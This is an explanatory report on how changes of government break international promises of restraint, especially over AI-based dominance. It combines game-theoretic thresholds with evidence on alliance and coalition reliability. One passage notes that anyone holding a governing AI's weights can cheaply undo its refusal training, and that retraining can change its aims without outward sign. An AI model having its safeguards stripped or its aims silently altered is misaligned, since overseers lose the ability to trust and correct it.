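# How changes of government break promises of restraint, and whether AI-run states would keep them longer

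## Why a promise of restraint depends on who governs later

A restraint commitment is a promise by a state or other self-governing body, made in an agreement, not to take some action in future even when it could gain by taking it. Suppose that two states, A and B, could each build a technology that would let its owner dominate the other, and that they agree not to use it for fifty years. In year ten, B's government changes, and people who campaigned against the agreement replace the ministers who signed it. B's laboratories, army and treaty are unchanged, but A has to reassess how far it can rely on the promise. Competent negotiators for A would have considered the same question before signing, when they had to guess who would govern B over the next fifty years.

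A state that makes a promise of this sort can still take the forbidden action. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States, acting alone, might persuade its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival if it had such AI and they did not. The paper defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not to do something in the future, and calls it credible when the other side believes that the state will keep it. It lists "foreclosure guarantees" among the ways to make a pledge credible. These are steps after which the state would find the action very hard or impossible. If B could dismantle the technology for good and prove that it had no second copy at a secret site, A would have little reason to care who won B's elections. Patell and Guest think such proof is extremely difficult for AI systems. Without it, each new government of B inherits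 the promise and is still able to break it.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a pause far longer than fifty years. In this "long reflection", humanity would put off irreversible choices about its future while it works out what it values. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the idea in a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He says humanity would first cut its risk of extinction to almost nothing and gain far more knowledge and technical power than it has now. It would then spend tens of thousands of years without settling other stars or building civilisation to any one plan, while perhaps ten billion people debate what is worth having. The argument for waiting is based on past moral errors. Wiblin and Harris give the example of Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of international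 cooperation who also thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had more moral worth than others. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today are making mistakes as bad, and a civilisation that spread to the stars too early would carry those mistakes with it.

Toby Ord, who founded the charity-pledge organisation Giving What We Can with MacAskill, made the idea part of a larger plan in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The essay *What is existential security* quotes the plan's three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflects, and only then sets about achieving its potential. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, collects guesses about how long the reflection should last. They include Ord's "centuries (or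 more)", the million years that MacAskill suggested in another 2018 interview, and the "thousands or millions of years" that Wei Dai wrote of on the forum LessWrong in 2019.

The actor in these descriptions is humanity. But unless one government rules the world by then, a pause will consist of promises among several states. If one state can make an irreversible choice for all the others, the pause lasts only as long as the least reliable state keeps its promise. For example, a probe sent fast enough toward a distant galaxy eventually gets beyond the reach of anything sent after it, so whoever launches it has chosen for everyone.

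This reverses an argument MacAskill made when he spoke to Wiblin again in February 2026. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligent AI. A coalition of, say, five countries building such AI together would therefore be safer than one country, because all five are unlikely to become authoritarian. That reasoning suits a joint project, in which the members that stay democratic can check the others. In a pause, each additional signatory is another government that might be replaced by one that leaves, and having more signatories helps only if the remaining members can stop the one that leaves.

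A single world authority with a monopoly of force would remove the need for promises between states, but creating one is among the large, hard-to-reverse decisions that the reflection is supposed to postpone. According to the EA Forum entry, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson make a similar criticism. They argue that to make humanity safe enough to reflect, people would almost certainly first have to settle questions about global governance and space colonisation, which are the questions they meant to reflect on. If the critics are right, the parties will have to start relying on one another's promises before the world is safe.

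A state that votes every four years would hold a dozen elections during the fifty-year pause of A and B, and 2,500 during the ten thousand years that MacAskill mentioned. Patell and Guest can consider a shorter period, since rivals who expect to catch up with the United States need its restraint to last only until the strategic situation changes. A party to the long reflection can't expect a similar point after which it would no longer need the others' restraint.

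The reflection also differs from an ordinary arms agreement because its purpose is to let people change their minds about what matters. A party whose aims are the same after three centuries has arguably wasted that time. But a party whose aims change may also stop supporting the pause. It may sincerely conclude, after much thought, that the time has come to settle the stars, while its partners are still thinking.

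### Power shifts and preference shifts

A commitment problem arises when an agreement would benefit all sides but fails because someone will later have reason to break it. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a survey of formal work on why bargaining ends in fighting, contrasts this with the problem of missing information, in which states may misjudge one another's strength or resolve and each has reasons to bluff. Better information would solve that problem but not a commitment problem. State A may know exactly what weapons state B has, and know that B's present ministers are sincere, and still refuse to sign because it can see that B will later benefit from breaking the agreement and that nobody can hold B to it. Both sides then end up in an arms race or a war that they would have preferred to avoid. Powell calls the emphasis on commitment problems a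 research "bet" on limited evidence and does not claim to have proved that they are the main cause of long conflicts. He expects missing information to matter a good deal when fighting first breaks out.

The later reason to break a promise can come from a power shift, which is a change in what a party can do to others. In outline, Powell argues that such a shift can ruin an agreement because a declining state can secure something by fighting today, and the rising state may be unable to offer it as much to keep the peace. The rising state can hand over only what there is to divide today, and for the future it can credibly promise only what the weaker state will still be strong enough to insist on. Nobody would believe a more generous promise, since the rising state will have no reason to honour it. If the balance moves fast enough, the offer falls short and the declining state fights, even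 though neither side is hiding anything and fighting destroys part of what they were dividing. Powell grants that the shift has to be very large for this to happen, and that states can probably offset some of it by putting more of their resources into arms.

The reason can also come from a preference shift, a change in what a party's rulers want to do. Patell and Guest call this a "type shift". In formal models, a state's type is the set of its characteristics that others cannot observe, and the relevant one here is how much it would like to exploit an advantage over them. They point out that the standard models of signalling between states hold this type fixed, while real states' types change, sometimes wildly, when new people make the decisions or the same people change their aims. B's change of government in year ten is purely a preference shift, because the new ministers have different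 aims but B has gained no weapons.

The difference matters for anyone designing an agreement. When power shifts, the main difficulty is making the penalty for breaking the promise larger than a gain that keeps growing. When preferences shift, the successor may also not regard the penalty as a penalty. Ministers who value their country's reputation abroad will give up a great deal to protect it, but the same treaty clause hardly restrains a successor who won office by scorning foreign opinion and so loses little when that reputation suffers.

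In practice, the two are likely to occur together. Patell and Guest cite the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely to explain why rivals may expect a state's aims to grow more aggressive as it nears domination. No official has ever held power on that scale, so a record of moderate conduct gives rivals little evidence of how officials would use it.

Inside B, a change of government shifts power from one faction to another, while to A it looks like a change in its partner's aims. Powell cites work by de Figueiredo according to which a governing party that expects to lose office for a long time may fix a policy rigidly, even though it would prefer to stay flexible, because otherwise its opponents will choose the policy. B's original ministers may have had a similar reason for agreeing to fifty years. An agreement signed for that reason has domestic opponents from the start, so A would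 do well to find out whether its own agreement is of this kind.

The discussion below covers preference shifts and the changes of government that cause many of them. These shifts can do damage before they happen. If A thinks in year zero that the probability of a hostile successor is above a certain threshold, which can be defined formally, it will either refuse to sign or act while it still can.

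### Four kinds of turnover

Turnover is the replacement of those who govern a party. In the mildest kind, the new leader has the same backers as the old one. For example, B's prime minister retires, and her political party chooses her deputy to replace her. He inherits her supporting coalition, the groups in society whose backing keeps a leader in office. Those groups still have whatever interest they had in the pause.

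A new supporting coalition takes over when, for example, an election brings in a party whose voters worked in the industries that the pause shut down. The constitution and the treaty are unchanged, but the government now answers to different people, who may want the opposite of what the previous coalition wanted.

A change of regime also changes the rules of government, as when a group of officers suspends parliament and rules by decree. MacAskill worries about one such change, in which a democracy turns authoritarian. A regime can change without a new leader, as when an elected president abolishes elections, so a partner that watches only for new leaders would miss some changes of regime.

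The fourth kind is still hypothetical. A governing AI is an AI system that makes or carries out a party's main political decisions, and turnover occurs when the party installs a new one or retrains the old one. For example, B's defence ministry might replace the system that sets its policy with a later model. Retraining is more awkward for A, because the system keeps its name but has different aims. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that made it refuse certain requests. A would therefore need evidence of how the system behaved when B installed it and of everything B's engineers have done to it since. Retraining may leave no outward sign, whereas a coup is hard to hide. This bears on the claim that AI-run states, whose main decisions a governing AI makes, would keep their promises longer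 than human governments do.

These kinds overlap. A revolution can replace leader, coalition and regime within a week, whereas a new governing AI might leave all the human office-holders in place. Preferences can also shift without a turnover. A minister who stays for fifteen years may tire of a pause she negotiated herself. Turnover sometimes helps the pause by bringing in people who care about it more than the signatories did, although A can hardly plan on that.

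### How a promise ends

Suppose B's new government wants to be free of the promise. It can commit an open breach, which means doing what B promised not to do while the agreement is still in force. In this case, B deploys the technology in year eleven and either announces it or waits for A to notice.

B can instead withdraw lawfully if the agreement allows it. B gives notice, waits out the required period and can then act. It has broken no law, and A has had some warning, but at the end of the period A faces the same technology as it would after a breach. If a fifty-year agreement lets either side leave on a year's notice, A's planners only ever have B's promise for the year ahead.

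The remaining course is quiet reinterpretation, in which the government leaves the text unchanged but reads it differently. B's new lawyers might conclude that a "defensive trial" of the technology is not a "use" of it. Patell and Guest show how easily wording allows this. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2014, on consultation between the president and Congress before a war, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end well within a week. Had the bill become law, a president could have ordered such a strike and maintained that, under its definition, no significant armed conflict had taken place.

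Technologies with several uses create more opportunities for this. Patell and Guest observe that an AI system with no threatening abilities of its own might still contribute to research whose results are useful for attacking others. B could keep a promise about AI weapons to the letter and still gain the same advantage through its research institutes.

Of the three, reinterpretation is the hardest for A to respond to. A breach gives A grounds to retaliate, and a withdrawal gives it a date to prepare for. When B insists that it is complying, A must either argue about definitions while B's programme advances, or treat the agreement as broken and risk looking like the party that ended it. A successor that wants to act freely without being known for breaking promises has good reason to reinterpret them instead, so a count of open breaches will understate how many promises a change of government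 has ended.

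## How likely a hostile successor must be before trust fails

A state can accept some risk that its partner's next government will turn hostile, because refusing to trust the partner has drawbacks too. How much risk it can bear depends on what it would lose by acting now and what a hostile government could do to it later. Patell and Guest work out this relation in their paper's appendices with a small game between two states, adapted from models by Powell and another political scientist, James Fearon. In their game, a state tries to convince a rival that it will hold back, rather than convince a challenger that it will fight, as in Fearon's games.

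### A game of promises and preventive war

One player, the front-runner, expects to gain an AI-based advantage so large that it could dominate the other, the rival. Patell and Guest call them State A and State B. Those letters are reversed from the fifty-year pause, where B was the state whose government changed, so this section uses "front-runner" and "rival" to avoid confusion.

The front-runner is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained front-runner would gain nothing by dominating the rival, while an aggressive one would gain V_D. The front-runner knows its own type, but the rival knows only the probability, π, that the front-runner is restrained.

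The game has three stages. At t0, chance determines the front-runner's type, and the front-runner then promises restraint and sets a penalty, m, for breaking that promise. At t1, the rival sees the penalty and either starts a preventive war, which ends the game, or holds off. If it holds off, the front-runner has its advantage by t2 and chooses whether to exploit it. The payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Front-runner gets | Rival gets |
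|---|---|---|
| The rival starts a preventive war | −c | −c |
| The front-runner exploits its advantage | V_D − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −V_B |
| The front-runner holds back | 0 | 0 |

Here c is the cost of war to each side and V_B is the rival's loss from exploitation. Patell and Guest assume that V_B is larger than c, so the rival would rather fight than submit to domination.

The game can be solved by working backward from the last move, at t2. A restrained front-runner never exploits its advantage then, since it would incur the penalty and gain nothing. An aggressive one does so only if its gain, V_D, is greater than the penalty, m. Otherwise both types hold back, and the rival can safely hold off without knowing which type it faces. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types make the same promise. In this game it exists only when V_D ≤ m.

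The rival can't learn the front-runner's type from the promise. If only restrained front-runners made the promise, the rival would trust any state that made it. An aggressive front-runner could then make it too, avoid the war, and decide at t2 whether to break it. It would get at least zero that way, which is better than −c. Patell and Guest find one exception, an aggressive state so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

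Spending money in advance to prove good intentions fails for a similar reason. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding the war, so it will spend at least as much to look harmless. Once spent, the money doesn't affect the state's choice at t2. The penalty m works differently because only a state that breaks its promise incurs it.

### Adding a change of government

So far the front-runner's type has stayed fixed. In their Appendix F, Patell and Guest let a restrained front-runner turn aggressive between t0 and t2 with probability p, for instance because new people have come to power. A rival that holds off then gets 0 with probability 1 − p and loses V_B with probability p, so its expected payoff is −pV_B. If it fights, it gets −c for certain. It therefore holds off only if pV_B ≤ c, which is the same as

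p ≤ c/V_B.

For example, if the rival would lose 20 units from war and 100 from domination, the threshold is 20%. When the chance of a hostile successor is 15%, the expected loss from holding off is 15, and the rival keeps the peace. At 25% it fights, even though it is certain that the current government is sincere. If domination would end the rival as a state, a loss it might value at 1,000 units, the threshold falls to 2%. A more destructive war raises the threshold, so a rival will tolerate a less reliable partner if fighting that partner would be ruinous.

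The derivation assumes that a front-runner that has turned aggressive will exploit its advantage. By the reasoning at t2, it will do so only if the gain, V_D, is greater than the penalty, m. Patell and Guest say that a change of type can break the pooling equilibrium, but that equilibrium exists only where the penalty is at least as large as the gain. In that case, an aggressive successor would hold back like everyone else, and p would make no difference. The threshold therefore applies only where some possible successor would find breach worth the penalty.

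Appendix F also assumes the rival is sure that the present government is restrained. Since both types make the same promise, the rival can't have learned this from the promise. If the rival is only 90% sure, and p is 10%, the chance that a restrained government will be in charge at t2 is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The risk it must weigh against c/V_B is then 19%, almost twice p.

Patell and Guest say theirs is only one way to model the problem, and a small change repairs it. Real successors differ in how much they would gain from a breach and in how much the penalty would hurt them. The relevant p is the probability that the government at t2 judges that it would gain more from a breach than it would lose from the penalty. Suppose the negotiators foresee three possible governments. One has a 90% chance of taking power and would gain 5 units from a breach, another has an 8% chance and would gain 20,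 and the last has a 2% chance and would gain 100. With a penalty of 10, the probability of breach is 10%. Raising the penalty to 25 cuts it to 2%. A rival with a threshold of 5% would refuse the promise with the smaller penalty and accept it with the larger one, although the last government would still break it.

The parties can make dangerous successors rarer, for instance through constitutional rules that keep extreme factions out of office, or they can raise the penalty for breaking the promise above what any plausible successor would gain by breaking it. The first approach leaves some risk every year, which adds up over a long pause. If the penalty were high enough, the rival would no longer need to worry about elections, but only if every possible successor would feel it.

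The threshold also depends on other assumptions in the game. The game assumes that the front-runner's advantage is certain to arrive, but a real rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible. A rival that puts the chance at one half has half the expected loss, and with the earlier figures it will tolerate a 40% chance of a hostile successor. This fits Patell and Guest's view that restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain. The game also assumes that a preventive war succeeds, and a rival that doubted this would have another reason to wait.

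The threshold is lower when a state has a less harmful option than war. Before a restraint agreement exists, a state with doubts can decline to sign and build up its own forces. If an arms race would do it 5 units of harm and protect it as well as a war that would do 20, it would sign only when p was 5% or less. A risk far too small to make the state go to war can therefore still keep it from signing a treaty.

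### Adding up the years

Patell and Guest consider one possible change of type, but a long pause could bring hundreds. The arithmetic below is this report's own extension of their threshold over time. It keeps c/V_B at 0.2 and assumes a 2% chance each year of a government that finds breach worth the penalty. In a country that votes every four years, about one election in thirteen would produce such a government.

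The probability that at least one such government arrives within T years is 1 − 0.98^T, which is 19.9% after 11 years and 21.5% after 12. A rival deciding at the outset would therefore accept a pause of 11 years but refuse one of 12. Doubling the length of the pause roughly halves the highest yearly chance that the rival could accept.

| Length of pause | Highest acceptable yearly chance, one partner | Average wait for a hostile government at that rate | Highest acceptable yearly chance for each of five parties |
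|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 2% | 50 years | 0.4% |
| 50 years | 0.45% | 225 years | 0.09% |
| 1,000 years | 0.022% | 4,500 years | 0.0045% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0022% | 45,000 years | 0.00045% |

No political system has lasted long enough for anyone to observe rates as low as those in the bottom two rows. A state that joined a thousand-year pause on these terms would have to rely on an argument that its partner's politics will stay safe, because the partner's record could not show it.

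The last column applies when any one of five parties can do the damage alone. If each has a 2% chance per year of getting a hostile government, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6% a year, and the cumulative chance passes 20% in the third year. Each party has to worry only about the other four, so it faces a lower risk of 7.8% a year, but that risk also accumulates to more than 20% by the third year.

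These figures depend on three doubtful assumptions: that changes of government are independent of one another, that the yearly chance stays constant, and that a hostile government does irreversible harm as soon as it takes power. Relaxing these assumptions does not always make the figures worse.

Changes of government in different countries may well have a common cause. A worldwide depression, or a discovery that makes breach more profitable, could bring opponents of the pause to power in several countries at once. If all five governments always changed together, the yearly chance of at least one failure would drop from 9.6% back to 2%. But any failure would then involve all five, leaving no government loyal to the pause to resist the breach.

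The assumption of a constant rate matters more for very long pauses. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every ten years as the habit of restraint takes hold. The total risk then never exceeds about 18%, so a rival with a threshold of 20% could agree to a pause without an end date. If the chance stayed at 1%, the same rival would accept a pause of at most 22 years. For a pause of many centuries, a partner whose politics grow steadier over time is therefore better than one whose politics stay moderately steady. The rate could also rise, for instance if advances in the technology increased the gain from breaking the promise.

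If a hostile government does immediate and irreversible harm, as assumed so far, the rival has no time to respond. If the rival would instead recognise half of all such governments early enough to fight them, it would lose 20 units rather than 100 in those cases, and its average loss from a hostile successor would be 60. It could then tolerate a total risk of one third, and the longest pause it would accept would grow from 11 years to 20. If it could always recognise the danger in time, it could agree to a pause of any length, because it would never lose more by waiting than by fighting now. A hostile government might also lose office before it was ready to act.

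The calculation also gives a loss in year 900 the same weight as a loss next year. Few governments plan that way. One that cared only about the next decade would accept a thousand-year promise even if a hostile successor were much more likely, and its own later governments would bear the remaining risk.

### Leaders who act on who comes next

In the calculations so far, successors are chosen at random, and nobody can influence or anticipate them except by going to war. The political scientist Scott Wolford has built three models in which leaders and their foreign rivals take turnover into account when they bargain.

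The earliest paper, Wolford's *The Turnover Trap* (2007), is about new leaders. It assumes that successive leaders of a state may differ in resolve, roughly their willingness to fight rather than give way, and that others cannot observe a leader's resolve. It also assumes that a leader's chance of losing office depends on how she bargains and on the outcome of any conflict.

In such a setting a new leader has reason to bluff. If foreigners discover that she would rather concede than fight, they will press her for concessions, so she acts more aggressively than an experienced leader with the same resolve would need to. Her rivals test her to find out whether the toughness is real. Amanda Licht, a political scientist who has worked with Wolford on the problem, explains in Binghamton University's *Turnover test* that both sides would prefer to avoid a war, but each has reasons to act in ways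 that make one more likely.

Bluffing makes p harder to estimate. A new government that means to keep a restraint commitment may still hint that it could leave, either to get better terms or to discourage others from testing its resolve. A partner that takes these hints at face value will overestimate the danger and may start the war it was trying to avoid, while a partner that dismisses them all will miss a government that is serious about leaving. A successor with a long public record would gain less from bluffing, because others would already know more about its leader's resolve.

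In *Same as the Old Boss?*, Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021) tested the idea on disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. If new leaders and their rivals fall into this trap, disputes should become less likely to escalate over a leader's time in office, as both sides learn more. This pattern appeared only for democratic leaders with no connection to their predecessor's supporting coalition and for autocrats who had inherited their predecessor's coalition, as Bashar al-Assad did when he followed his father as president of Syria in 2000.

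Ratner explains in *The Leftovers*, a newsletter article on the study, that a fierce reputation is worth acquiring only if foreigners know little about the leader and the leader expects to stay in office for some time. An autocrat who has just seized power may not last, and he has enemies at home to deal with first. A democratic leader from the same party as her predecessor is already familiar. An autocrat's heir meets both conditions. He is secure, and he has a freer hand in foreign policy than a democratic heir, so foreign governments learn little about him from knowing that he has his predecessor's backers. A partner that watches only for changes of coalition would overlook him. However, the study measured whether disputes escalated and does not show that such leaders break more agreements.

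Wolford's next model, in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (2012), is closer to the problem of an inherited promise. He assumes that successors can renegotiate the settlements they inherit and may have different preferences from the leaders who made them. He also assumes that the terms of a settlement affect whether the incumbent stays in power. The rival's current behavior therefore depends on who is likely to succeed the incumbent.

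If the likely successor is much like the incumbent, the rival has little reason to help the incumbent stay in office. An incumbent who needs favorable terms to keep her job may then demand more than the rival will give, which in the model can lead to war. If the likely successor is tougher, the rival may make concessions it could otherwise have avoided, to keep the incumbent in office. If the likely successor is softer, the rival may attack to bring the incumbent down and get better terms from the next leader.

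This means that the rival in a restraint agreement can sometimes lower p by making concessions to the present government. Suppose again that the rival would lose 20 units by going to war and 100 by being exploited. At a 25% chance of a hostile successor, its expected loss from holding off is 25 units, so it would fight and lose 20. If trade concessions helped the present government win re-election and so cut the chance to 15%, the expected loss from holding off would fall to 15. The rival would then gain from making the concessions if they cost it less than 5 units. Governments that understood this could benefit from having frightening domestic opponents and would have less reason to win those opponents over to the agreement.

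Elections can also affect whether governments reach an agreement at all. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks during which one government might lose office, with any deal it makes before the election becoming the starting point for its successor. The threat of electoral defeat can either help the talks or make them fail, depending on how the interests of the two governments and the voters align.

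In Wolford's third model, the rival attacks a government that it knows to be peaceful. *Wars of Succession* (Wolford, 2018) adds the assumption that some leaders are better than others at winning wars, so the state's bargaining power jumps when a hawk replaces a dove. It also assumes that a decisive enough war can protect a settlement from later renegotiation. The rival can then do better by attacking the dove and fixing the terms than by making a peaceful bargain that a hawkish successor will reopen.

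When a soft incumbent faces replacement by a tougher leader, the 2012 model predicts that the rival state will make concessions to her, while the 2018 model predicts that it will attack her. The 2018 model depends on the war producing a lasting settlement, and in its simplest form it leaves out the option of helping the incumbent stay in power.

It is uncertain whether a war over a technology such as advanced AI could make a settlement last. Bombing a country's laboratories would destroy equipment but leave much of the knowledge, so a hawkish successor could rebuild, and the attacker would only have gained time. A war that ended with foreign inspectors in every large data centre would come closer to Wolford's assumption, but it would be much harder to win. States are therefore most tempted to attack a peaceful government when the forbidden capability depends on a few sites that would take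 decades to replace.

Turnover can also give a rival a reason to keep the peace. The World's *The leftovers* (2021) summarises an argument by the political scientist Robert Schub. If deterring an aggressive neighbour is expensive enough, war can look cheaper, but waiting becomes more attractive when the neighbour may soon have a new leader. The new leader might be milder, and if not, the weapons bought in the meantime can still be used in the war that follows.

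Schub compared states' leadership turnover, military spending and wars. Among states that spent heavily on their militaries, those with two changes of leader in the previous ten years were about 2 percentage points less likely to be attacked by their adversary in a given year than those with none. Among states that spent little, turnover had no measurable effect. Past turnover is an imperfect measure of what the adversary expected, and states that replace their leaders often may differ in other ways that affect war.

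Patell and Guest's p counts only governments that turn from restrained to aggressive, so it misses the opposite change, which Schub describes. Suppose the rival thinks the present government is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive, and that a restrained government has a 10% chance of turning aggressive before t2. If aggressive governments never change, the chance of facing one at t2 is 55%. If they have a 70% chance of giving way to a restrained government, that chance falls to 20%, which is just low enough for the rival to hold off under the earlier figures. Frequent turnover therefore helps when the present government is probably hostile. But states are more likely to sign a restraint agreement when moderates are in office, and then most of the changes that matter will be for the worse.

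## What the record of alliances and treaties shows about turnover

The calculations above assumed a figure for the chance of a hostile successor. Political scientists have tried to measure how often changes of government undo international promises, and most of their evidence comes from military alliances. States have signed hundreds of these treaties over the past two centuries, and a war shows fairly publicly whether an ally keeps its word.

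### How often allies keep their word

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared what states did with what they had promised and found that allies honoured their commitments about 75% of the time. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, arrived at the same figure with new data. Earlier studies had suggested that a state's allies joined it in war only about 25% of the time. The 2000 paper questioned how those studies measured reliability, because many alliance treaties apply only in specified circumstances, such as an attack by a particular country, and an ally that stays out of any other war has broken no promise.

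Later counts are lower. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 1816–2003 and put compliance at 50%, with a sharp difference between an earlier and a later period. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over two hundred years. They also find that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, particularly those with many members, though a few closely related cases account for the low figure in that group.

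The answer depends a good deal on the definition of reliability. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, points out in *Measuring alliance reliability* that the usual method counts an ally as faithful only if it enters the war, so a state that gives military help without joining the fighting is not counted as faithful.

None of these figures estimates p, the chance that a restrained government gives way to an aggressive one. They cover failures of every kind, including leaders breaking their own promises, and they count only alliances tested by war. To isolate the effect of turnover, researchers have to compare states whose governments changed with states whose governments did not.

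### New leaders with different backers

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) made that comparison in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. They collected data on changes of supporting coalition, in which a new leader drew support from different domestic interests than the previous one. Mattes described a borderline case in an interview, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023). When Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel as German chancellor in 2021, a different set of parties took office, but his Social Democrats had also been partners in her government. Because the two leaders' supporters overlapped, Mattes would not have expected much change in foreign policy.

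The study examines whether states in two-state alliances from 1919 to 2001 ended them before their scheduled end date. Non-democracies were more likely to do so after a new supporting coalition took over, while a new coalition had no effect on how likely democracies were to end an alliance early.

A state whose partner is an autocracy therefore has more reason to watch who backs a new ruler than who the new ruler is. On this evidence, an heir like Bashar al-Assad is less likely to end an alliance early than a general who takes power with the support of a different ethnic group or industry.

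The result is a correlation with more than one possible explanation. In a non-democracy, a new coalition often takes power through a coup or an uprising, and a ruler who is fighting for survival at home may drop foreign obligations whatever his supporters think of them. The study also counts only alliances that a state ended openly and early. It would not count as a failure a government that let an alliance lapse on schedule, or one that kept the treaty but quietly reinterpreted it or stopped preparing to honour it.

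In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) asked whether the pattern holds outside alliances. They added data on how far a country's votes in the United Nations General Assembly shifted from one year to the next, when states lifted economic sanctions they had threatened or imposed, and how imports changed between pairs of states. Their data cover all countries with more than half a million people from 1919 to 2018.

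In all four areas (alliances, UN voting, sanctions and trade), foreign policy changed more after a new supporting coalition came to power. For sanctions, this is true only when the United States is excluded, because American sanctions policy is unusually steady. After a new coalition took over, democracies changed their policies on alliances, UN voting and sanctions less than other states did. In trade they did not, and a new coalition made change more likely in both groups.

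Mattes explains that she and Leeds chose the four areas partly because they divide voters to different degrees. Few people care how their country votes at the UN, while trade deals have obvious winners and losers. A pause on a profitable technology would be more like trade, since particular firms and towns would lose by it. If trade is the better guide, a democratic partner may be no steadier than an autocratic one in keeping a long pause.

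### Whether elections make democracies worse partners

The finding that democracies are at least as steady as other states surprised some scholars, because democracies replace their leaders so often. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argued that rotating majorities weaken a democracy's promises, because one majority makes an alliance and a later one must decide whether to honour it. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, summarise the reasoning by saying that governments may feel less bound by what their predecessors agreed.

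Leeds and Mattes accept that new majorities may want new policies, but they think democratic institutions limit the change in two ways. The first is how leaders are selected. A leader in a two-party democracy needs the votes of about half the electorate, whereas Mattes suggests that an oligarch may need the support of only 5% of the population. Any two majorities of the same electorate must share some voters, while two groups of 5% may share none. Successive democratic leaders also compete for voters near the political centre, which makes their policies more similar. Mattes gives this as part of the reason Joe Biden kept much of Donald Trump's trade policy, since both wanted blue-collar workers' votes.

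Legislatures, courts and officials can also block or delay a leader who does want change. Political scientists call these "veto points". Trump complained about NATO throughout his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States stayed in. In South Africa, a court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Veto points probably explain less about UN voting, which the executive controls. Since democracies are steadier there too, the overlap between successive coalitions may explain much of their steadiness.

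If Gartzke and Gleditsch are right, a democracy's promises should become more likely to fail when it gets a new supporting coalition. Leeds and Mattes expect those promises to hold about as well as before, with failures clustering in non-democracies that have new coalitions. The 2009 study of alliances supports Leeds and Mattes, as do their later results on UN votes and sanctions. But the 2009 study measured whether states ended their treaties early. A democracy could leave a treaty in force and still refuse to fight when its ally called for help, so Gartzke and Gleditsch may be right about a kind of failure that these data do not capture.

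A small risk at each turnover can also add up to a large one when turnovers are frequent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an autocracy gets a new supporting coalition every 20 years and that each one has a 30% chance of abandoning an agreement. A democracy gets one every six years, and each has a 10% chance of abandoning it. Over 60 years the autocracy's total risk is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the democracy's is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The democracy is a third as likely to abandon the agreement at each turnover, but almost as likely to abandon it over the whole period. A study that detects no effect of turnover in democracies therefore cannot rule out a small effect that would matter over a long pause.

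Nieman and Gibler raise a different objection in a guest post for the blog Political Violence at a Glance. They argue that democracies appear to be better allies only because their commitments are rarely tested. Countries with peaceful neighbours find it easier to become democratic, since they can spend less on their armies and do not need to concentrate power. Their alliances are also less likely to be called upon, so they have fewer chances to break them. If they are right, a democracy's good record partly reflects its safe region, and would be a poor guide to how it would behave in a tense rivalry over a decisive technology.

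On present evidence, a change in the coalition that supports the government is a clear warning sign that an autocracy may break its promises, and a weaker one for a democracy. The evidence does not show that democracies would keep a promise that was burdensome at home and under constant strain abroad.

### New leaders and troops abroad

Governments also make promises when they send troops to fight alongside allies, and turnover seems to weaken these commitments more generally. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero won the Spanish election of March 2004 and brought 1,300 soldiers home from Iraq in less than two months. François Hollande, elected president of France in May 2012, withdrew French combat troops from Afghanistan by November, about two years ahead of the planned handover to the Afghan government.

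Pilster and colleagues tested whether such cases are typical. They identified 43 military operations between 1946 and 2001 in which two or more countries fought together with more than 1,000 soldiers in all. They excluded the country leading each operation, because it has more reason to stay until the end, and studied the 143 contributions that 62 other states made. In 33 of these, the contributing country changed its leader during the operation. In 19, after some disagreement with the leading country, it left early or changed what its troops were doing before the leading country did.

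That definition also counts a country as having defected if it keeps its soldiers in place but orders them to stop fighting. This is close to quiet reinterpretation, which the alliance data leave out.

A change of leader raised the likelihood of early withdrawal by about 10 percentage points on average, after allowing for features of the country and the operation. That is a large increase, since only 13% of all contributions ended early. Pilster and colleagues suggest several reasons. New leaders may hold different beliefs about when force is useful. They may read bad news from the front more honestly because they did not decide to go in. They also have less to lose by leaving, since they did not use their own political influence to persuade allies and voters that the operation was worthwhile.

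The estimate is fragile, however, because it rests on 19 withdrawals and 33 changes of leader, and reclassifying a handful of cases could alter it noticeably. It was positive in all four main statistical models, but in two of them it was significant only at the loosest conventional level. Pilster and colleagues also counted any new leader, whether or not the supporting coalition changed. They could not separate the two kinds of change, because only two democracies in their data, Ireland and Italy, changed coalition and then withdrew. Ireland left the UN force in Cyprus, and Italy left the multinational force in Lebanon.

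They found no clear sign that a new leader mattered less in democracies than elsewhere. This may differ from the alliance results because a president can usually order troops home, while ending an alliance is a larger, more public step that more people have a chance to oppose. A restraint agreement that depended on executive orders alone would be vulnerable to a change of leader in the same way as a troop deployment.

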